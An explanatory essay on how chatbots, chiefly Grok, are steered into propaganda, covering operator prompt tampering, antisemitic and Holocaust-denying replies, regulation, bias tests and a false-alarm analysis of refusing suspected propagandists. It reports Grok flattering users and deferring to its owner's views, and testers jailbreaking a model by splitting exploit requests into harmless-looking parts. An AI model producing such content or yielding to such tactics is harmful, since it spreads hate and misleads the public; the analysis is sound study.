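xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and then confirmed more or less this explanation. An "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that the change had circumvented its review process (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the statement). xAI reversed the change, promised more checks and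 began publishing Grok's prompts. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Some critics suspected Musk, who had been posting about the subject, but nobody has shown that he ordered the change.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes a similar incident from February. Users had asked Grok to show its reasoning about who spread the most misinformation and found an instruction to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer blamed a colleague who had previously worked at OpenAI, and said that Musk wasn't involved and that the company had reversed the change.

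Users caught these changes to Grok's instructions partly by luck, because one appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning and the other showed up in a reply to a post about a puppy. An instruction that made Grok slightly more sympathetic to the white genocide theory, and only when someone asked about South Africa, might have lasted much longer.

### Doubts about the Holocaust death toll

Also in mid-May, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of about six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. Its answer called for "primary evidence" because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", though it described the scale of the tragedy as undeniable. Historians already have an enormous amount of primary evidence, including Nazi documents, deportation records and population counts from before and after the war, even though the request for it sounds like scholarly caution.

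A later Grok answer gave a "programming error" as the cause. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI hadn't clarified whether the change of 14 May was responsible. Grok's explanation is weak evidence, because a model normally can't inspect its company's records. It generates explanations of its mistakes the same way it generates any other answer, so they can be plausible but wrong.

### From "politically incorrect" to Hitler

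In June 2025 Grok said that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. This was correct, but Musk said Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to change it. He asked X users for politically incorrect but true statements to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man.

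Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok's antisemitic posts came on 8 July, after an account named Cindy Steinberg, probably run by a troll, appeared to celebrate the deaths of children in floods in Texas. Grok matched the account to a woman in a video screenshot, but Michigan Public reports that she had no apparent connection to it and that what seems to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021. Grok then drew attention to the surname with "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use about Jewish names.

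Andrew Torba wrote that "incredible things are happening". A user commenting under his post asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps. Neo-Nazi accounts elsewhere on X goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust.

On 9 July Musk blamed Grok for being "too compliant to user prompts". Two days later xAI put more of the blame on its own software. According to its statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, an update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions. They told Grok that it was not afraid to offend politically correct people, and that it should follow a user's tone and context, reply like a human and be engaging.

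xAI said it had identified these lines through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the problem goes away. In its account, they had made Grok set aside its core values to please users. The update was live for 16 hours.

Musk's explanation was incomplete, since Grok had also produced some Nazi references without being asked. People did goad it, and the threads contained hateful posts for it to imitate, but xAI's instructions had made it much more susceptible to both. The apology didn't list the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims as a cause, although xAI had removed it on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, thought the instruction had encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic text from its training data.

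The Anti-Defamation League called xAI's update to Grok "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic", Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to the chatbot. But some users objected to xAI's fix, calling for the return of "MechaHitler", a video-game villain whose name Grok had adopted. One wrote that xAI had lobotomised the chatbot. Their complaints resemble "Tay's Law", the far-right belief that only safeguards keep an AI from becoming a white supremacist. However, xAI had added instructions in July 2025 that pushed Grok towards the extremist posts, and the posts stopped when the company took Grok's replies offline.

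xAI released Grok 4 the next day. The Decoder reports that the model's displayed reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before answering questions about the Middle East, immigration and abortion. xAI said it intended to correct this. A user who cited one of those answers as an impartial opinion might have been repeating the view of the chatbot's owner.

### Auschwitz in French

In November 2025 an X user asked Grok to comment under a post about a French neo-Nazi. Grok replied in French, claiming that the crematoria at Auschwitz had facilities for disinfecting against typhus with Zyklon B, that their ventilation suited this purpose rather than mass executions, and that the traces of cyanide were too small for repeated gassings. A longer extract in The Jewish Chronicle (2025) shows that Grok also attributed acceptance of the established history to repressive laws, one-sided education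 and a cultural taboo.

The Auschwitz Memorial answered that SS documents, testimony and photographs prove that the Nazis murdered people in the gas chambers. The ventilation is not evidence against murder, because it removed the gas quickly after each killing. The argument about residue also fails, because hydrogen cyanide kills people faster than lice and at much lower concentrations. A room where the SS gassed people could therefore easily contain less residue than one where they deloused clothes.

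This reply was particularly useful to Holocaust deniers. It used technical language, vaguely cited "independent analyses" and explained why respectable historians disagree, so they could share it without cropping anything out. The post stayed up for three days, and more than a million people saw it, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. But many of them may have seen it because somebody was condemning it.

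Grok then posted that its answer had been wrong and described the evidence for the gas chambers. X added no clarification of its own. When the Associated Press tested Grok that Friday, its answers about Auschwitz appeared accurate.

The cause is uncertain without an explanation from the company. The reply closely resembled the claims of David Irving, a British writer whom an Austrian court convicted of Holocaust denial in 2006, so Grok probably drew on denialist text from its training data, X or the web. Two French rights groups, LDH and SOS Racisme, blamed X's algorithms and lack of moderation in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), which announced their criminal complaint. They may be right that X gives Grok worse material, but one reply isn't enough evidence to establish that.

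### The investigations

Denying Nazi crimes against humanity is a criminal offence in France. Several ministers reported the post, and Paris prosecutors added it to an investigation of X that they had opened in January 2025 over suspected manipulation of its algorithm. The prosecutors said they would examine how the AI worked.

The investigation grew again after Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, in early 2026. In February, investigators searched X's Paris offices. Turki (2026) reports in *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* that Musk missed a voluntary interview on 20 April and that denial of crimes against humanity was still among the suspected offences. Musk called the investigation politically motivated, and X denied wrongdoing.

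In May investigating judges took over the case. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). That step can lead to a trial but isn't a finding of guilt. At the end of August, Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether a company is responsible when its chatbot produces Holocaust denial.

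The European Commission opened its own investigation of Grok in January 2026, but over the sexualised images. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) treats the case as a test of whether the EU can enforce its existing rules, and asks what anyone can expect with more contested content if the EU can't enforce them against images of child abuse. Holocaust denial is one of the easier kinds of extremist speech to act against, at least in France, because a law covers it. A misleading answer about race and IQ, however, would usually be legal.

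### Vulgar jokes and a meme about slavery

In March 2026, X users started a trend of asking Grok for "vulgar" posts. Grok blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough stadium disaster, in which 97 of them died, although a 2016 inquest had found that the victims were unlawfully killed. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) reports that a Sky News analysis also found obscene attacks on Islam and Hinduism in Grok's posts.

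When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok replied that it was a response to "a user's request for vulgar football banter". It said the post wasn't hate speech under British law because football fans aren't a protected group, but it listed religion as a protected characteristic (LBC quotes the reply). That defence therefore wouldn't cover the posts about Islam and Hinduism.

X told a parliamentary committee that it had acted on Grok's posts and that its engineers were investigating. Sky Sports' *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* found that some requests for vulgar comments were no longer getting a reply. The posts caused distress, but they are less useful as propaganda than a calm falsehood because few readers would mistake an obscene joke for a scientific finding.

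A case from November 2026 is closer to the usual tactic of asking a chatbot to confirm a claim. An account had posted a meme that attacked "white guilt" and played down the Atlantic slave trade. Musk, Grok's owner, asked Grok whether the meme's claims were true, and it called them "mostly accurate". Another user then asked Grok whether Musk was replying to a Nazi account. Grok said yes and quoted several of the account's posts, including one saying that being called a Nazi "feels like a compliment".

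*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) treats the second answer as a telling verdict on Musk. That answer is better evidence than the first, but only because it quotes posts that anyone can look up. "Mostly accurate" is a poor rating for a meme that makes several claims at once. If four of five claims are right but the argument depends on the fifth, the rating may be technically fair and still leave readers believing the argument.

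### Why an operator's instruction does the most damage

These incidents have three kinds of cause, and in July 2025 all of them contributed.

| Cause | Who can get a distorted answer | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Anyone, including people who ask neutrally | Read the system prompt if the company publishes it, and watch for sudden changes across many conversations |
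| The user's wording or earlier messages | The user, and anyone who sees the answer later | Ask the question neutrally in a new conversation |
| Posts, web pages or training data | Anyone whose question draws on that material | Open the cited sources, and compare answers with and without web search |

The extremist answers in everyday propaganda probably come most often from users steering the chatbot, because anyone can do it. But steering distorts only that user's answers, so another person can ask a neutral question and find that the chatbot normally disagrees with the screenshot. When the chatbot has relied on bad sources, a reader can at least follow the links, if there are any.

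An operator's instruction can distort a chatbot's answer even when the user asks a neutral question, and repeating the question to verify the answer produces the same distortion. If a thousand users get the same answer because of one instruction, their agreement reflects a single decision by the company and doesn't independently confirm the answer.

If an instruction forces a chatbot to confirm a claim whatever the evidence shows, it will say yes whether the claim is true or false. The answer therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence for the claim. Hostile users and bad sources can also produce worthless answers, but they don't control the answers everyone else gets.

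Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor at Binghamton University, told Czopek that all models are "aligned" to some set of ideals or preferences. He is right, and no chatbot is neutral if neutrality means that no human choice influenced the answer. But an instruction to ignore sources that criticise the owner decides part of the conclusion in advance, which an instruction to check several sources does not. Publishing system prompts helps outsiders tell which kind of instruction a company uses. It reveals much less about training, which can produce the same slant without any written instruction.

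### Gab's chatbots and an AI lead author

Gab deliberately had its chatbots produce extremist claims, which xAI says its own chatbot did by accident. In early 2024 Gab offered nearly a hundred chatbots, including imitations of Hitler and Donald Trump. Besides the line about the Holocaust, the instructions for its default chatbot, Arya, told it to oppose vaccines and to believe that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US presidential election was rigged. A longer version of the instructions, which users extracted in 2024, described Arya as unbiased and impartial before listing the opinions it had to hold.

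Since Gab advertises Arya's right-wing leanings, the deception mostly begins when a user passes its answers off as the opinion of "AI".

In March 2025, a paper disputing that human emissions are the main cause of global warming listed the chatbot Grok 3 as its lead author. It appeared in *Science of Climate Change*, a journal published by a Norwegian group that rejects mainstream climate science. The four human co-authors included the astrophysicist Willie Soon, a longtime critic of that science. Promoters presented the paper as free of human bias, and Agence France-Presse reported that one blog post about it had more than a million views.

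The human co-authors had guided Grok's work, so their judgement was still involved. Someone had to choose the question, decide which drafts and sources were good enough, and submit the result. A model can usually generate arguments for either side of a dispute, as GPT-4o did when Costello and colleagues told it to argue for or against conspiracy theories. With different guidance, Grok could have produced a paper defending the mainstream view.

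A paper is still easier to check than a screenshot, because it gives its arguments and references in full. But other scientists would have to do the same checking if the four people had written every word, so naming Grok as lead author adds nothing to the case. It may even weaken the case, because a lead author is supposed to answer for mistakes and a chatbot can't.

### When Grok was too "woke"

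Grok has also frustrated many people on the right by contradicting them. Tangermann's *MAGA Angry as Elon Musk’s Grok AI Keeps Explaining* collects examples from 2025. One user asked why centrists were so much smarter than "leftards", and Grok answered that no evidence showed they were. It cast doubt on Trump's claim that petrol cost $1.98 a gallon and called Musk a top spreader of misinformation. One user wrote of being "stupefied at how anti-American it is".

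Many of the disputes were ordinary partisan ones, although Tangermann calls the people complaining far-right. Grok's critics treated its answers as verdicts just as readily. In a widely shared exchange, a user suggested that Trump's supporters liked Grok less as it got smarter, and Grok accepted this flattering premise, replying that its facts and nuance could clash with their expectations. Grok also said that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right. People quoted this as a confession, although chatbots are unreliable sources on their own training. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined in before the 2024 election. After Grok chose Kamala Harris as the better president, he asked which chatbot was supposed to be the left-wing propaganda machine.

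Grok's disagreements with Musk and his supporters are good evidence that it doesn't simply repeat their opinions. They don't show that it is neutral, because other kinds of pressure can still change a chatbot's answers. Grok rejected the white genocide theory in March 2025 but called it unclear in May.

Complaints about Grok continued after its failures in 2025. In July 2026, a user of the right-wing forum Free Republic posted *I MADE GROK ANGRY* (Lowell1775, 2026). The user had asked Grok for anecdotes about Black care workers abusing white nursing-home patients. Grok called the request "narrative curation", declined to continue, and invited the user to ask a specific question about data instead. The user said Grok was also insulting.

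Somebody tagged the thread "censorship". The post includes only part of the conversation, so it is hard to judge Grok's tone, and nothing in it identifies the user as an extremist. But the objection to the request was sound. A collection of true anecdotes about one group, like the list of anti-vaccine advocates who had died of COVID-19, can't show how that group compares with others. Grok could have explained that without telling the user to go away.

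## What do AI companies and governments tell models to do?

AI companies publish some of the rules they want their models to follow. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and xAI posts Grok's system prompts online. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training and treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Models don't always follow these rules. OpenAI says in the *Model Spec* (2025) that its released models don't yet fully follow it, and Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution.

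### Facts and values

Someone who asks a chatbot about race and IQ may want to know whether genes cause the score gap, which is a question of fact, or how much a country should spend on closing it, which depends partly on values. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about the spending, so a chatbot has good reason to describe several positions on that question without choosing one, but it would be misleading to treat the factual question the same way.

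OpenAI tells its models to take an objective point of view by default, describing the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and giving more attention to those with better evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing political views with equal depth and rigour, but its constitution reserves this treatment mainly for questions where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who won't like it.

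The cause of the IQ gap is a difficult case for both companies. Geneticists have no reliable way to test it, so a model might treat the evidence as ambiguous and present the two sides as equal. A good answer would admit the uncertainty but also explain why the usual arguments for a genetic cause fail.

xAI has put more emphasis on boldness. On 8 July 2025 it removed an instruction that encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims. But *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), a third-party copy of a Grok 4 prompt, contains a version of it five days later. Grok should not shy away from such claims if empirical evidence, rather than anecdotes, supports them well. That is a defensible standard, and a model that applied it carefully would reject most race science. But race-science papers are full of charts and statistics, so a careless model could easily take them for good empirical evidence.

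On questions of value, xAI's approach has been closer to its competitors'. An undated Grok prompt that elifuzz reproduces on GitHub tells the model to present the relevant perspectives without favouring any, and not to blatantly endorse parties. Google spokesperson Lauren Fine similarly told The Washington Post that Gemini's responses "don't favor any political ideology". Her statement covers political opinions but doesn't address how to handle a false claim that one political side likes.

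### Loaded questions and one-word answers

In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Model Spec to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). Such a rule helps with questions like the one put to Grok about which group was to blame for mass migration, but it helps less when a user leads the model to a false conclusion through a series of true premises.

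xAI's permission to ignore forced formats has a similar gap. It applies to subjective political questions, but "Is the IQ gap genetic, yes or no?" looks like an objective scientific one. Anthropic gave Claude a broader permission in the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, which it published in November 2025. Claude could decline to give a one-word answer on any complex or contested issue, and explain why a short answer wouldn't be appropriate.

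The rules also differ on what to do when a user objects to an answer. The prompt that elifuzz reproduces tells Grok to reconsider whenever a user corrects it. Grok should push back only if it is confident in its facts and the question doesn't involve politics or a refusal. The prompt doesn't tell Grok to give in on political questions, but it gives no instruction to stand firm on the subjects where users are most likely to apply pressure.

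Outsiders can examine these instructions only because xAI and Anthropic publish them. Techyes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of a report from The Verge, found that they were two of the few major companies that did so in May 2025. But publication is not a complete safeguard. Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts but did not find a line that the company had blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

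### Arguments on request

In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to help users argue that Black people are "dumber than white people". The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards" according to Global News, was more than 200 pages long. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. It defined what was acceptable, which was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable" (quoted in Gizmodo).

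Meta's guidelines allowed chatbots to "create statements that demean people on the basis of their protected characteristics", and gave the paragraph about Black people as an example. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and, after Reuters asked about it, removed passages that allowed chatbots to flirt with children. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the "examples and notes in question" erroneous. But Common Dreams points out that he didn't say Meta had changed the rule on demeaning statements, so it was unclear whether the paragraph was still acceptable.

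Meta could have defended a narrower rule. A student preparing for a debate, or a teacher who wants pupils to find the flaws in an argument, may need a chatbot to write out a case it shouldn't endorse. A rule for such requests could require the chatbot to say whose argument it is presenting and where that argument goes wrong. Permission to demean people because of their race is much broader, and it would let a propagandist get a finished paragraph with no attribution or criticism to crop out.

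Anthropic's prompt for Opus 4.5 was closer to the narrower rule. It allowed Claude to make the best case for almost any position, apart from very extreme ones such as those advocating targeted political violence. Claude had to frame this as the case the position's defenders would make, and end with opposing views or factual objections. These safeguards work well for someone who reads the whole answer, but they are at the beginning and the end, where they are easiest to crop.

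OpenAI has separate rules against hateful content directed at protected groups and against contributing to "extremist agendas that promote violence". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists both rules from the February 2025 version of the spec. A calm paragraph claiming that one race is less intelligent than another doesn't obviously promote violence, so the rule on hateful content would have to cover it. According to the same list, users can override the default of objectivity. A user can therefore ask for a one-sided essay, and the model must distinguish persuasive writing from hate.

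### When the user may be a propagandist

OpenAI's strictest principles forbid using its models for persecution, terrorism or genocide, or for "targeted or scaled exclusion" and manipulation. Asking one loaded question about IQ is none of these, even if a movement later uses the answer. In its discussion of mistakes, OpenAI's Model Spec mentions that social media may amplify a model's words, but its example is inaccurate and damaging information about a person. A misleading screenshot may instead come from an accurate answer that someone has cropped.

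Anthropic's constitution gives Claude a more useful test for ambiguous requests, which is to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best for the whole group. It also warns against assuming bad intent on thin evidence, although clear signs of bad intent can justify declining a request that Claude would otherwise accept. A teacher and a propagandist who asked the same question about IQ would therefore get the same answer until one of them revealed more about their intent.

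Neither company seems to have a specific rule for when a user intends to misrepresent an accurate answer. Their rules on honesty and objectivity govern what the model tells the user, but a cropped screenshot misleads other people.

### The US order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Models that agencies buy must be truthful when people ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and must be politically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

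The order doesn't require models to treat hereditarianism as equal to mainstream genetics, and its truthfulness requirement counts against doing so. But it names diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideological threat, and its description of that threat includes both suppressing or distorting facts about race and the concept of systemic racism. Someone could therefore complain that a chatbot's warning about race and IQ suppresses facts, or that an explanation based on discrimination is ideological. Both complaints would be weak if the chatbot described the evidence accurately, but a cautious company might soften the answer to avoid them.

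In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two requirements into contracts for language models and to obtain basic documentation from sellers, such as their acceptable-use policies and summaries of how the models work. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies heavily on disclosure and doesn't prescribe answers to particular questions. It also covers only what the government buys, so Gab can still sell the public a chatbot with openly right-wing instructions.

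The order may still affect everyone's chatbots, because training a separate model for the government is expensive. When Anthropic published a test of political bias in November 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* presented the test as a response to political pressure. Fortune notes that Anthropic says it began training Claude to be even-handed in early 2024, well before the order. Political pressure may therefore explain the timing of the test's publication better than Anthropic's decision to begin the training.

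### European hate-speech law

European governments have more power than the US government to punish people for hateful speech. A 2008 EU decision requires member countries to criminalise public incitement to violence or hatred against racial and religious groups. They must also criminalise public denial of the Nazis' crimes, at least when it is likely to stir up such violence or hatred. France doesn't require proof that the denial was likely to incite anyone.

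These laws apply to public statements. If a chatbot denies the Holocaust in a private conversation, the denial generally becomes public only when the user posts it, and the user may then be committing a crime. Grok posted its reply about Auschwitz on X, so the reply was public from the start and French prosecutors could treat it as a possible offence.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to let people report illegal content. The largest platforms, including X, must also assess and reduce the risk that their services spread it. It is less clear how the Act applies to a standalone chatbot. The Act protects a company from liability for illegal material that users supply, as long as the company doesn't know about it or removes it quickly after finding out. But a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, so the company may not have that protection.

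The EU's AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI, but it contains no general ban on false or hateful answers. Race science will therefore often be legal in Europe unless it counts as incitement or insult under national law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes to its models' behaviour because of local laws. That would help people tell whether a chatbot had declined a request because of a law or company policy.

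### Do the models give balanced political answers?

The Washington Post tested six models on political questions in June 2026 (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper used more than two dozen questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, on topics such as the death penalty and taxes on the wealthy. Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words. A reporter read the answers and recorded whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both.

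OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, and only right-leaning ones once. DeepSeek's model was nearly as one-sided. Gemini gave both sides 93 percent of the time, according to The Decoder. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave wholly left-leaning answers more often. Gab advertises Arya's conservative principles, but the model gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones.

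The Post asked every question five times to check for consistency. It used another AI model to classify the repeated answers, and the model's classifications matched the reporter's in 98 percent of cases. But OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context.

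Anthropic has a point about the word limit, since the original researchers used the same prompt but allowed longer answers. Still, Gemini included both sides within 30 words almost every time, so the limit can't fully explain why the others didn't. The test is also a fair guide to the kind of short answers that people screenshot.

A larger problem is that the Post's scoring counts two-sided answers as unbiased whether or not both sides deserve a hearing. Gemini, for example, was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory for its resources. Whether to do that is largely a question of values, and some people will think even this question needs two sides. But the same scoring would also count an answer as balanced if it gave two sides on whether the Holocaust happened.

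Brookings, a think tank, gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a political scale. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. Refusing to choose from a list of opinions is sensible for a chatbot that tries to stay neutral, but it shows little about how the chatbot would discuss the same subject in an ordinary conversation.

Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to requests from opposite political sides. A model loses points if it writes a strong essay for one side and a weak one for the other. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. A Claude model did the grading, which is a reason for suspicion, although it ranked two competitors above Claude.

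Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

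Fairness to both sides doesn't guarantee accurate facts either. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, as did nearly 52 percent of Grok's. The study also found that 90 percent of election answers failed, but that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors, so it is a much weaker guide to how often the chatbots were wrong.

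Grok's biased answers in that study mostly favoured the right, whereas the Post found more wholly left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones. The two tests asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so both results may be correct. Someone who wants to prove that Grok leans left or right can cite whichever test supports that claim.

### Do they reject antisemitic and extremist claims?

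The Anti-Defamation League's AI Index tests models on material closer to what extremists use. Between August and October 2025, ADL researchers gave six models prompts on 37 topics, including antisemitic stereotypes, claims about Zionism and extremist conspiracy theories. People and AI models evaluated the answers. The table shows the overall scores, as reported by JNS, beside the results of Anthropic's test of even-handedness.

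| Model family | ADL score (out of 100) | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 80 | 95% |
| ChatGPT / GPT | 57 | 89% |
| DeepSeek | 50 | Not listed |
| Gemini | 49 | 97% |
| Llama | 31 | 66% |
| Grok | 21 | 96% |

Grok came second of five in one test and last of six in the other. For the five model families included in both tests, the rank correlation is −0.1, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. Five families are too few to establish much, and the tests may have used different versions of each model. But the results show that a chatbot can treat political opponents alike and still fail to challenge claims that the ADL considers hateful.

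ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports that the format of the request made a large difference, with models doing best on survey questions and worst when summarising documents. In one test, researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and write talking points supporting it. Some summaries of hateful material included arguments for claims such as Jewish control of the financial system, with no counterargument or warning. A propagandist could use such a summary as is, presenting the article's claims as the chatbot's without mentioning the article.

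The ADL gave higher scores to models that declined such requests and explained why. That makes sense for talking points in favour of Holocaust denial, but an accurate summary with a clear warning might be more useful to a historian who needs to know what a denialist article claims. The overall score also includes answers about Zionism and Israel. People disagree about when criticism of Israel becomes antisemitic, so a model could lose points partly because its answers differ from the ADL's position on a political question. The models generally did better on Holocaust denial and traditional antisemitic stereotypes, where the facts are much clearer.

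An earlier ADL study, *Generating Hate* (2025), described Claude and GPT as particularly biased against Israel, and Llama as the most biased of four models across a range of topics. Claude's high score in the later index might mean that it had improved, but the ADL had also changed its method and the set of models it tested.

Chatbots' answers can also be worse in languages other than English. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, ADL researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok eight prompts in English and Persian and collected 800 responses. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* reports that all four rejected antisemitic ideas less effectively in Persian. When researchers used a derogatory Persian term to ask whether the United States had behaved in a "Jewlike" way, the Persian answers mostly discussed international relations and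 rarely mentioned antisemitism.

Some other prompts concerned the war itself, such as whether Americans were dying for Israel. Reasonable people may disagree about how firmly a chatbot should reject that claim, but the difference in sources is hard to excuse. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian. Grok did cite sources, including a Star Trek fan account on X. A user who wanted a weaker rebuttal could ask in Persian and post only a translation, which most English-speaking readers could not easily check.

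## What should a model do when it suspects an answer is wanted as propaganda?

When someone asks a chatbot about race and IQ, the model has the question, the earlier conversation and sometimes a public thread to go on. It doesn't have any screenshot or caption the user might later make from the answer. It can guess what the user intends, which is much less reliable than it might seem, or write an answer that is hard to misuse whoever asked.

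### Who else asks like that

The clearest signal is a stated purpose. A user who asks for a quote to prove that Black people are inferior has made the purpose plain, although even that user could be a researcher testing the model, like the ADL's testers who requested talking points for Holocaust denial. But anyone can leave the purpose out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives an example from computer security, where outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get the model to help them exploit known software flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective, but in ten sessions the testers split the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, and the model answered them. Only four of those sessions led to a working exploit, each time with help from a second model, but someone collecting quotes needs far less help than that.

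Users can also invent a respectable purpose. Anthropic found the model slightly more willing than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

A series of leading questions is weaker evidence that a user wants propaganda. Someone who gets a chatbot to confirm true premises about race and IQ one at a time may be setting a trap, but may also be a student working through a textbook, or someone who has just read a hereditarian blog and wants to know where it goes wrong.

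Demands for one word are common for dull reasons. People are on their phones, or they are tired of long answers.

A user who questions a chatbot in a public thread doesn't necessarily want to mislead the people who can see the answer. Mei and colleagues found that 51 percent of English-language interactions with Grok on X were requests for information. Fact-checking was more common deep in threads, where arguments happen, so a bystander who doubts a racist claim may summon Grok in the same thread as the person who posted it. Half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after two days.

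Reading the conversation only partly helps a model judge how an answer will be used. When Mei and colleagues had Gemini classify users' interactions with Grok on X, it sometimes mistook a debate for a request for information, especially when the debate was about disputed facts. It also failed to categorise many vague requests that the researchers could label after reading the whole thread. Even a correct label describes only what the user asked for, which doesn't show what they will do with the answer.

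### Most alarms would be false

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot about race and IQ, and 200 of them want propaganda. A detector catches 90 percent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else, so it flags 180 people who want propaganda and 490 who don't. If the chatbot refused to answer everyone flagged, about 73 percent of its refusals would be mistaken.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real share of propagandists. The table shows how much the result depends on that share, for a detector that always catches 90 percent of propagandists.

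| Share of askers who want propaganda | Flagged users correctly identified, with 5% false alarms | Flagged users correctly identified, with 1.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 11% |
| 2% | 27% | 55% |
| 10% | 67% | 87% |

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5 percent of harmless ones on average across seven easy test sets. It made no mistakes on code and maths problems, but on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, it wrongly flagged between 2.9 and 6.1 percent, depending on which model it was built on.

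HERALD looks for harmful requests, and a detector for people who want a quote to misuse as propaganda would probably do worse. A request for a weapon looks nothing like a maths problem, but an honest question about race and IQ can be identical to a dishonest one.

The hypothetical detector also misses one propagandist in ten, and the rest can reword the question and try again. Seven independent attempts would give each of them about a 52 percent chance of getting through. A teacher who gets a refusal has less reason to persist, so over time the refusals may mostly stop people who meant no harm.

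A company that sees one account ask the same loaded question 300 times in different words has much better evidence that the answers are wanted as propaganda than any single message provides. It can investigate that account without changing the answer everyone else gets.

### Five possible replies

Refusal is the simplest option. A model that won't discuss race and IQ produces no claims about them for anyone to misuse. It also avoids errors about the genetics, which is a real advantage for a weak model that often makes them.

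An answer without an explanation gives users what they asked for. Adults can ask for reasons if they want them, and many people find unrequested explanations irritating.

A model should present both sides of questions that depend on values. If its training has biased it towards one view, readers will still learn that another exists and can look into it.

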